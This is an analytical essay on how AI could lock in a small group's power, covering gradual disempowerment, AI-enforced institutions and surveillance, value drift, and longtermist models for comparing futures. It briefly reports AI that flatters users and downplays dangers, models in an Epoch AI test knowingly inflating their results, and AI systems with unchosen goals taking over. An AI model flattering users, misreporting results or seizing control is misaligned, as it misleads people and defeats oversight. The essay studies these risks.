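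In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocrats who lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution. Many of them stayed rich, and most other people gained. He thinks people and AI agents with different goals could likewise benefit from trading with each other, and that the agents' interests may matter morally too. His post *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful outcome in which people and AIs share power.

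Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade when machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retired people do. He added that each person is already weak compared with the rest of society combined, and the law still protects them.

But the law protects individuals partly because nearly everyone wants the same protection. AI agents might want their property to be secure from one another but have no particular reason to protect people's property. If Barnett is right, people could be very comfortable but unable to change the rules they lived under. Whether that would be a loss in itself is a moral question that can't be answered by showing that people gain from trade.

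### A few providers or nobody in charge

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave every human without power. If AI is aligned, he argues, some people will still own the capital, hold office and run the AI companies. A few dozen people would control the leading states and developers. Truthful AI could warn them that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other. A slow process would also give them time to respond. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

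This is a strong objection to the claim that nobody would be in charge, but it doesn't show that most people would keep their influence. Davidson accepts that most people could lose it while a small elite kept its own, even if nobody set out to seize power. In the housing example, that would happen if every ministry rented its AI from the same two companies and could no longer work without them. The companies could then change thousands of rulings by changing a model's instructions.

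The objection is weaker if there are many providers. To give the other side its best case, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In this scenario, customers increasingly choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. A minority sees the problem but has to use the same AI to keep its share of the economy, and that share shrinks anyway. A company offering more honest AI would lose customers. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with more potential to disempower them, which may be a mild early example of that pressure.

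Competition between providers therefore has two opposite effects. It protects users from a company that tries to steer them, because they can leave, as some participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment were inclined to do. But it also makes it harder for any company or ministry to slow down, even if its leaders want to. Two providers might quickly agree to keep humans in certain decisions, but the public would have to trust the few people who negotiated the agreement. If there were 20 providers in rival countries, no single company could dictate the terms, but the providers might never agree.

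## How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

A small group might gain control of the leading AI through a coup or because everyone had come to depend on its systems, but it would still have to keep that control. Rulers have often failed at this. Hitler's planned Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years. If rulers with AI did no better, most of the long-term future would still be undecided when they fell.

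In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They reason that people could store a detailed record of the goals without losing any of it, that AI systems could keep working towards those goals, and that a powerful enough institution could stop anything from disrupting the work.

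They claim only that this would be feasible for people who wanted it and would pay for it. They say little about how likely anyone is to try, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals can't be changed later. They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every way the systems' goals might change. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stopping all progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

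### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it depends on who counts as able to make the change. Suppose a ruler dies and leaves AI systems to enforce his constitution. They could easily repeal it, but he designed them never to try. It is unclear whether that makes repeal impossible.

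Finnveden and colleagues ask instead whether far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. By that test the dead ruler's constitution is locked in, whatever his AI systems could do in principle. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a dictator's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

Others use the word more loosely. *Here Are The Pathways* applies it to features of the world, typically harmful ones, that stay stable for centuries or longer, a definition that would include the Roman Empire.

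The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", from the Forethought paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It covers effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last about as long as civilisation does, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. His example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change completely, but the early result could still affect everything that followed.

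### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. With advanced AI, the founders of an institution might be able to leave behind working copies of their brains, run on a computer, that could answer such questions. Failing that, they could spend years explaining their aims to an AI system, one difficult case after another, and then store the system. The aims could be almost anything, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or a rule that all major decisions be made democratically.

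Computers can correct small storage errors by keeping several copies and restoring all of them to whatever the majority says. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are corrupt, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to be corrupt, and the probability falls to about one in 100,000. With seven, it is about one in 3 million.

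These figures assume that errors affect each copy independently. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a bad software update corrupts every copy at once, the chance of failure is about one in 1,000 whether there are five copies or fifty. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents, such as a meteor that destroys the whole computer. An institution would therefore keep its copies in many different places.

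Even widely scattered copies would not last for ever if their number stayed the same. Each year brings a tiny chance that all of them are lost together, and over unlimited time that becomes a certainty. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that the number of copies has to grow, but only as fast as the logarithm of time. If each copy has a probability µ of destruction in each period, survivors replace any that are lost, and there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving for ever is

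P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

Suppose µ is 10 per cent a year and the owner keeps 2 × log₁₀(t) copies in year t, rounded up, with a minimum of one. The owner would have only 12 copies after a million years and 18 after a billion, yet the data would have about a 66 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Most of the risk falls in the first three years, when there is only one copy.

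Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from events that affect every copy in the same way, such as a fault in the system that finds and replaces damaged copies. Beyond a certain point, extra copies give no further protection.

### Keeping the institution loyal

Even if an AI system is stored perfectly, it can undergo value drift, a gradual change in what it is trying to do. Error correction makes sure that the program runs as written, but the program also learns, and what it learns might change its goals. If the goals were in a separate file, protecting that file would be enough. But an AGI's goals could be spread throughout the system, much as human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking.

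Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote. Five hundred years later, people can copy their minds, and one woman has made a thousand copies of herself. The founders never considered whether she should have one vote or a thousand. An AI guardian that has spent centuries learning about this new world may answer confidently, but it would be hard to know whether its answer follows from the founders' aims or has drifted from them.

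Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution start up several unchanged copies of the AI system from the founding, explain the situation to each in a different way, and have them discuss it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court as we do today.

The institution could use methods that need fewer resources for everyday work. It could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested version, put them through simulated emergencies, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. Tools that reveal what an AI system is thinking could help detect disloyalty, although Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how readable future systems will be. They also warn that constant resets and tests could do great harm if AI systems have experiences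 that matter morally.

If the original copies couldn't agree on an answer, the institution could choose a tolerable compromise and keep its systems away from the question. A more fearful institution could ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. If an institution kept thinking about ethics, its values might slowly move towards those of every other institution that did the same. It could then be stable only if its founders had started with the right values or were willing to see their values change.

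Majority votes among copies of an AI protect against drift less well than they protect stored data against errors. If chance experiences cause one copy in a hundred to drift, the others will outvote it. But if a bad argument exploits a weakness that every copy shares, they will all vote the wrong way, just as an electorate can when everyone follows the same AI adviser. Explaining the case differently to each copy would help only if the weakness depended on how the case was explained.

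### Holding off everyone else

The last step assumes an institution that already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, perhaps because most major powers agreed to set it up, and that can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether anyone could then overthrow it, and conclude that probably no one could, except aliens.

Natural disasters would be a small threat. Ord estimated a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that one will destroy humanity, or cause a collapse with no recovery, this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Machines should do much better, partly because they don't catch diseases. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, but machines could still get electricity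 from nuclear power stations.

People would be a greater danger, so the institution might watch them. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI system to each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than five times current world output. They report that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 6-fold fall would cut the annual cost to about $117 trillion, still nearly all of today's output, and a 300-fold fall would cut it to about $2.3 trillion, less than 2 per cent of output.

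The institution probably wouldn't need total surveillance, though. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to settle parts of space it didn't control. It might allow free speech, because public anger couldn't hurt it unless its own AI systems could also be persuaded.

A government with permanent power could still hold real elections and use that power only to ensure that they continued. The methods that make power permanent could therefore preserve a bill of rights as well as a tyranny.

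### What ended past regimes

No government has come close to lasting a million years, which is a good reason to doubt that a hold on power could become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of collapse might not apply after AGI.

| Cause of collapse | Example | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or outside influence | The Aztec empire fell to Spanish conquistadors and their native allies after about a century. | Only if one power dominated the world or defence became much easier than attack |
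| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of communist rule in the Soviet Union and China. | Yes, if medicine stops ageing or rulers hand power to AI systems |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread. | Not at first, because AI would speed up invention, but perhaps once little was left to invent |
| Rebellion from within | The Romanian army changed sides in 1989. | Mostly, if loyal machines replaced soldiers and officials |

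Researchers disagree about how much longer rulers would stay in power if they did not age. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an immortal Stalin would still rule Russia. Anders Sandberg disagrees in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used a database of political leaders to model how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power, and estimated that without ageing, authoritarian leaders would have ruled for about 16 years on average instead of about 12.

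Most dictators lose power to ambitious people in their own circle. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* similarly reports that coups caused more than half of about 145 irregular departures of leaders between 1945 and 2015.

Sandberg's estimate is reassuring if rulers only live longer, but less so if AI also removes the insiders who could overthrow them. Suppose a dictator has a 6 per cent chance each year of losing power to insiders and a 2 per cent chance of losing it through old age. These risks are invented, but they roughly reproduce his figures.

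| Risk removed | Average time in power |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5 years |
| Old age | 16.7 years |
| Insiders | 50 years |
| Both | No limit from either cause |

Ending old age adds only about four years to a dictator's rule while insiders remain a threat. Once loyal machines have replaced the insiders, old age is the main remaining threat to that rule.

A few rulers also last much longer than average, and one such ruler with enough power might make a temporary hold permanent. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, notes that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Longer lives may explain part of this, but dictators may also have become better at keeping power.

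A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, argues that values and institutions change largely because technology, the economy and the population do. The commenter expects all of these to change more slowly after a burst of AI-driven growth and the settlement of space, which would slow social change too. This seems plausible for the distant future. Before then, a ruler might face a century's worth of inventions within a few years, any of which could destabilize the regime.

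Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers may have a selfish reason to seek stability early. If AI speeds up wars and shifts in power, they may need much more stable institutions just to live out their natural lifespans. Once they have set up surveillance and loyal AI systems to get through the next few decades, extending their rule much further might take little extra effort.

### Lock-in escape velocity

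MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short hold on power can become permanent. He imagines a world government whose leaders can probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find ways to make another 20 years likely, and during those 20 they find ways to stay for 40 more. They never need a plan for ruling for ever, because they can use each period in power to secure the next.

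Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk halves every period, the chance that they hold on for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

If the risk stays at 10 per cent, their rule is certain to end eventually. The table also includes a case in which the risk keeps halving until it reaches 0.1 per cent and then stays there, perhaps because nobody can rule out a fault that all the AI systems share.

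| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 10 periods | After 50 | After 1,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Halves until it reaches 0.1% | 81% | 78% | 30% | 0% |
| Halves every period | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If a group's risk of losing power starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the risks add up to only 20 per cent, so a group that survives the first few periods faces little further risk. But if the risk never falls below some fixed minimum, however small, the total grows without limit.

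However, a hold on power could greatly shape the future without lasting forever. If each period is twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, ten periods cover more than 10,000 years. Rulers whose risk of losing power stayed at 10 per cent per period would still have a 35 per cent chance of lasting through all ten, which is longer than all of recorded history.

The calculation doesn't show whether real risks would fall like this. A ruler might use the first ten years to build better surveillance and more reliable AI, or might make new enemies and quarrel with old allies. But MacAskill is right that the decisive moment could come long before anyone can lock anything in. He suggests the American founders may already have had this kind of influence. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and could last far longer if the United States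 built AI-enforced institutions on them.

The same process could also help people avoid a hasty decision. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the leading country pausing AI development for a month. By the end, its leaders might see that they need another month, and later several more. He also imagines a one-month world convention that adopts a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiates it. "Viatopia" is his name for a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be.

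Jacob Watts, a reader, replied that such a convention looks like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. He added that a ruler who wants power now will probably want it later, whereas people who pause to think may change their minds about pausing. A ruler's hold on power can therefore strengthen itself, while a pause is less dependable because people have to agree to it again each time.

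### Successors, self-modification and space

MacAskill describes other ways early choices could persist, some of which need neither an immortal ruler nor a world government. For example, rival countries could sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, provided each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

A hold on power could also become permanent if people design their successors. Children have never fully inherited their parents' values, and old ideas have partly died out with the people who held them. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator with this power wouldn't need secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Even in a free society, if everyone gave their successors the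 moral views of the day, there might be nobody left to notice the mistakes in them.

People could also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot might make himself unable to doubt, or a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Someone who made himself want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no reason to undo the change later. If most people live for centuries and some of them hold power, decisions made under social pressure in a single decade could last a very long time.

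Space settlement could make the first division of resources permanent. MacAskill thinks a star system might be much easier to defend than to conquer, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances. If each system belonged to whoever arrived first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began could stay strong indefinitely. Auctioning the systems instead would favour whoever was richest at the time. A mistake in designing a fairer procedure could also have lasting effects.

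MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, partly because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. But one minute of that output equals tens of millions of years of humanity's present energy use, so industry would first have to grow enormously. It is also uncertain whether defenders would keep their advantage. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

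Unlike Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill argues that lasting effects are likely, not just possible. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. One of his reasons is that people in power have often tried to entrench their beliefs. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and made attendance at Mass compulsory. A few years later, Elizabeth I banned the Mass and executed scores of Catholics.

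This is good evidence that rulers would want to lock in their values, but it also shows how easily they have failed, since Mary's policy barely outlived her. For a future ruler with the same motive, success would depend on whether AI could remove the obstacles that stopped Mary.

### Hanson's reply

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that a temporary hold on power could become permanent. He was responding to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which made an earlier version of the case that it could. Hanson argues that immortality gives an agent neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". It is also easy to imagine immortal agents competing with one another without any of them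 ever winning.

The members of a city or firm die, leave and disagree, but an institution made up of AI systems could keep the same members for ever or replace them with exact copies. Software is therefore a better comparison than cities or firms. An old program stops working mainly because the machines and other programs around it change, even when its own code is intact. Similarly, the voting constitution's words survived, but the world changed until nobody was sure how to apply them. Consulting the original AI systems might solve this problem, although nobody has tested it over even a human lifetime.

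Hanson also argues that permanent lock-in requires one power to take over the world. He thinks MacAskill's only convincing route to this was a very sudden intelligence explosion in which a single AI system far surpasses everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of such an explosion. The 2025 essay partly addresses this objection by adding routes that don't need a single winner, such as enforced treaties and star systems that nobody can conquer. But a few people could still rule permanently only if they could keep every rival from catching up.

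Hanson thinks that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it would do little for the people who lived under that power before then.

MacAskill's book proposed that humanity should take time to think before settling its values, and keep any one culture from crowding out the rest. Hanson's last worry is that a central power strong enough to restrain competition in this way could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill's more recent idea of short, renewable pauses reduces this danger because it needs less power at the start, but somebody would still have to enforce each pause.

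### Rivals and unreliable AI

Rivals make value drift much harder to avoid. The surest way for a regime to keep its values fixed is to stop learning, but that is safe only if nobody else can overtake it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A country that banned new technology to protect its AI systems from drift would likewise have to lift the ban or remain vulnerable once a competitor moved ahead.

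A regime that wanted to last would therefore probably have to dominate the world first and freeze its values afterwards. Until it dominated the world, it would have to keep improving its AI systems, and each new generation would be another chance for its goals to change. This would be a serious obstacle for any country, and a greater one for a company or a small group that has seized a single state.

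All of this also assumes that people can get advanced AI to pursue the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that this problem was unsolved but probably solvable with enough time and effort. In late 2026, developers' methods were still imperfect. The models in Epoch AI's research test knowingly inflated their own results.

If alignment is not solved, a hold on power could still become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think the most likely result would be rule by AI systems with goals that nobody chose, and those systems could use the same methods to stay in power. Nearly solving alignment could be almost as bad. If a ruler's AI system slightly misunderstood what the ruler wanted, its backups would preserve the mistake, and every copy consulted later would repeat it.

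## How to compare long-run trajectories under deep uncertainty

A small group that gained control through AI might keep it for ten years or for a million. Preventing the million-year case could matter far more, but nobody knows how likely it is. Philosophers have developed ways to compare possible futures despite this kind of uncertainty, but they disagree about how much we can learn from these comparisons.

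In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord (2023) represents the future as a curve whose height at any moment is the value in the world at that moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Value can include happiness, knowledge or equality, as long as it makes sense to add up amounts from different times. Ord doesn't discount the future, so a good year counts the same whenever it comes. The examples below use a scale on which the best possible year counts as 1 and a year with nothing of value counts as 0, so a century at 0.5 is worth 50 "value-years".

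### Four ways to change the curve

Ord describes four simple changes to the curve. The table applies them to an invented future that lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. Value starts at 0.2, ends at 0.9 and averages 0.8.

| Change | What happens | Effect on total value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything comes a fixed time sooner | (final value − present value) × years advanced | One year sooner: +0.7 |
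| Speed-up | Progress is g times as fast from now on | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/g) × duration | 1 per cent faster: +990 |
| Gain | Every moment is better by the same amount | amount × duration | 0.01 better: +10,000 |
| Enhancement | Every moment is g times as good | (g − 1) × average value × duration | 1 per cent better: +8,000 |

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes, and they assume that humanity's end date stays fixed. If faster progress also brings the end closer, as it might if a new technology eventually kills everyone, the one-year advancement reduces total value by 0.2 value-years and the speed-up reduces it by about 7,900, because humanity passes through the same stages of history but spends less time in them. In a later essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that we know too little about how progress affects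 the end date to be confident that general progress is good in the long run.

Each change has an opposite. A loss is the opposite of a gain, a diminution is the opposite of an enhancement, and a delay is the opposite of an advancement. Losing agency could be a loss or a diminution. If having no say makes every year worse by 0.1, however good the year would otherwise be, it is a loss. If the rulers instead waste half of what people could have achieved, the result is a diminution, which lowers value by 0.1 a year when it would have been 0.2 and by 0.45 a year when it would have been 0.9. A ruler who also banned new technology would add a delay.

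Ord warns that his method covers only value, not any part of morality separate from it, such as personal freedoms. People who think rule without consent is wrong even when it turns out well would have to weigh that wrong separately.

The method allows a comparison with extinction. If rule by a few permanently cut the average value of a year from 0.8 to 0.4, making such rule one percentage point less likely would be worth half as much as making immediate extinction one percentage point less likely. But a change counts as permanent only if it would not have happened anyway. Ord thinks this is a serious problem for many proposed enhancements, because someone else might have made the same improvement later.

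A single curve also hides differences between societies that are equally good overall. The philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis discusses "trajectory changes", lasting changes to the path civilisation takes. He and Nick Bostrom suggested treating civilisation as a point moving through a space with many dimensions, such as technology, coordination and wisdom. In that space, a contented dictatorship and a contented democracy are at different points even if Ord's curve has the same height for both.

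*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) sorts futures into four classes. In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events greatly harm it. In technological transformation trajectories, radical inventions change its course, and in astronomical trajectories it spreads beyond Earth. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. Rule by a few could occur in any of the four classes, since a dictator could control a single damaged planet or many healthy ones. The classes are therefore more useful for checking whether a plan works in very different futures than for judging who would be in charge.

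### How long would rule by a few last?

Suppose an action makes a future ruled by a few people one percentage point less likely, and that such a future would be worse by 0.4 a year. If the chance that this rule ends is the same every year, the expected gain from the action is

0.01 × 0.4 / r

where r is the yearly chance of ending. Dividing by r is the same as multiplying by the average number of years the rule would last.

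| Yearly chance that the rule ends | Average duration | Expected gain in value-years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 years | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 4 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 40 |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 4,000 |

The 8 per cent row roughly matches Anders Sandberg's estimate for past dictators. A programme that is certain to raise value by 0.1 for 50 years is worth 5 value-years. The action is better than this programme only if the rule's yearly chance of ending is below 0.08 per cent, which means it would last more than 1,250 years on average. Two people who agree about everything else could still choose differently if one expects AI-backed rulers to last for centuries and the other expects millennia.

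The ending rate affects the answer more than the other inputs do. Changing it from 1 per cent to one in a million multiplies the answer by 10,000, while making a future ruled by a few worse by 0.2 a year instead of 0.4 only halves it. There is no record of AI-backed regimes from which to estimate the ending rate. Discounting future value by 1 per cent a year would remove the problem by capping the gain at 0.4, but it would also assume that the distant future hardly matters.

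The table also assumes that if people avoid rule by a few now, they avoid it for good. In reality, a society that shares power could lose it later. If this has a yearly chance of its own, the formula becomes

0.01 × 0.4 / (chance that rule by a few ends + chance that shared power ends)

Suppose a dictatorship has only a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, while a free society has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The gain from the action is then 0.4 value-years instead of 4,000, because preventing a takeover delays dictatorship by only about a century on average. Preventing a takeover therefore has very large long-run value only if shared power can also be made to last.

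Uncertainty about the ending rate raises the expected gain. The gain is 0.4 value-years if the rate is 1 per cent and 4,000 if it is one in a million, so if the two rates are equally likely, the expected gain is about 2,000. Using the average rate, about 0.5 per cent, would give only 0.8, so we should average the gains rather than the rates. Even a 1 per cent chance of the lower rate gives an expected gain of about 40. Some people will distrust this calculation because almost all of that gain comes from a rate that is probably wrong.

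### The washing-out objection

If an action's effects fade fast enough, its long-run consequences hardly matter, however long the future is. This is the "washing-out" objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our effects on the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) tests the objection with a model that has the same kind of ending rate.

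Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. He deliberately makes this second option look weak by assuming that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that period would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

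The effect lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had gone extinct. If people stay on Earth, the money does more good reducing existential risk only if the combined chance of such events is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, which is a very demanding condition. If people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is about 1 in 7,400 a year. With settlement, cutting the rate of these events tenfold can make the money ten thousand times as valuable, because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long can also reach about a thousand times as many stars.

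These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's pessimistic assumptions. If the money instead cut the risk by one in ten billion, and a future Earth supported 100 times as much value as it does now, a rate of up to 0.6 per cent a year would be low enough even without space settlement.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the rate, as in the calculation above. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the yearly rate is no higher than one in a million. These possibilities alone make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test if we maximise expected value, but he is uneasy because the result may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. Many people think it is unreasonable to give up a sure benefit for such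 a small chance, but philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for when to ignore such chances.

He is also less optimistic about reforming institutions or values than about preventing extinction. A later government can undo a reform, or make the same reform if this one fails, so the ending rate is probably higher. This is a direct objection to trying to improve the long-term future by keeping power shared.

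### When the effects could go either way

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves asks whether we can know even if the long-run effects of our actions are good or bad. These effects need not fade with time. Helping an old woman across the road, for example, slightly delays both people and everyone they meet, and a delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives. That child's whole life, and the lives of any descendants, are then consequences of the help.

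These effects won't fully cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. The benefit to the old woman could easily be smaller than that.

Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless in practice. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does, so the two stories cancel out in the expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

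Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are too different to cancel out as the two stories about the dictator do.

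Efforts to prevent rule by a few often have this structure. Government oversight of AI companies, for example, weakens executives but strengthens officials. Suppose one reasonable estimate is that oversight lowers the probability of rule by a few by one percentage point, and another is that oversight raises it by half a point. With an ending rate of one in a million, oversight adds 4,000 value-years on the first estimate and subtracts 2,000 on the second.

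One response is to settle on a best guess and calculate. If both estimates seem equally good, oversight gains 1,000 value-years on average. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) notes that Greaves takes this "run the numbers" response seriously, while the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls it naive. He thinks a single probability does not adequately represent uncertainty this deep.

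The alternative is to keep a set of probabilities and take all of them into account when deciding. Greaves considers several rules for doing this. A liberal rule permits any option unless another one is better on every estimate, so it permits both oversight and no oversight. A restrictive rule permits an option only if nothing else is better on *any* estimate, so it forbids both. Under a third rule, there is no definite answer. This approach avoids false precision, but it may give no guidance about what to do.

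### Do political changes last?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that long-run effects rarely outweigh short-run ones, partly because most changes disappear surprisingly quickly. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, there were no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some longer-lasting effects, such as lower trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest, but these findings are few and often disputed.

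These studies are useful evidence against assuming that big events have lasting effects, but weaker evidence about who governs. The bombed cities recovered, but the military government that led Japan into the war did not return. The studies also cover a world where rulers died and needed many people's cooperation, and the case for lasting rule with AI depends on both of these changing.

Thorstad's other main argument is about forecasting. There are only a few studies of forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. He knows of none that test forecasts over centuries, outside narrow scientific fields. When forecasts are this unreliable, we should move large ones back towards zero. In a model he takes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, a forecast should be multiplied by

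1 / (1 + variance of the forecasting error / variance of the true values)

If the variance of the errors is 99 times that of the true values, a forecast of 4,000 value-years shrinks to 40. The formula assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes extreme outcomes very rare. If permanent rule by a few is a real possibility, that assumption may leave out the most important case.

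Thorstad adds that people may not know of a good option even if one exists. Some sequence of grants might greatly improve the next million years, but nobody could find it among the billions of other ways to spend the money. Attempts to improve the future can also backfire. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, put at least $30 million into OpenAI to make AI safer, and Thorstad suggests they may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems.

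Thorstad accepts some exceptions. The Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids funded by the US Congress, found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. Astronomers can predict asteroid paths well, and extinction would clearly last. Even here, the survey's value depends on a guess about how many people will live in the future. Using a low estimate of 10 trillion, Thorstad gives a cost of $7 per future life. But his stated inputs, one such impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that it causes extinction, give about $42,000. With a hundred times as many future lives, the cost would be $420, well below the several thousand dollars needed to save a life through the best health charities.

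### MacAskill's answer

Many people who accept the washing-out objection make an exception for extinction. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill argues that similar doubts apply to extinction. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, there would be a 75 per cent chance that another civilisation would replace ours.

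Preventing extinction would then mostly affect *who* lives in this part of the universe. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first seems. It is worth more than that only if we expect humans to do better than the replacements would, and that expectation is a judgement about the quality of a distant civilisation. The case against an AI takeover needs a similar judgement, because AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow such judgements about machines and aliens but not about different human governments.

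This makes it hard to treat extinction as a special case, but it doesn't show that we can predict the effects of political change. A sceptic could conclude that we are clueless about both. MacAskill's positive case is that AI could end the turnover of people, values and inventions that has kept history changing. History could then settle into one state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

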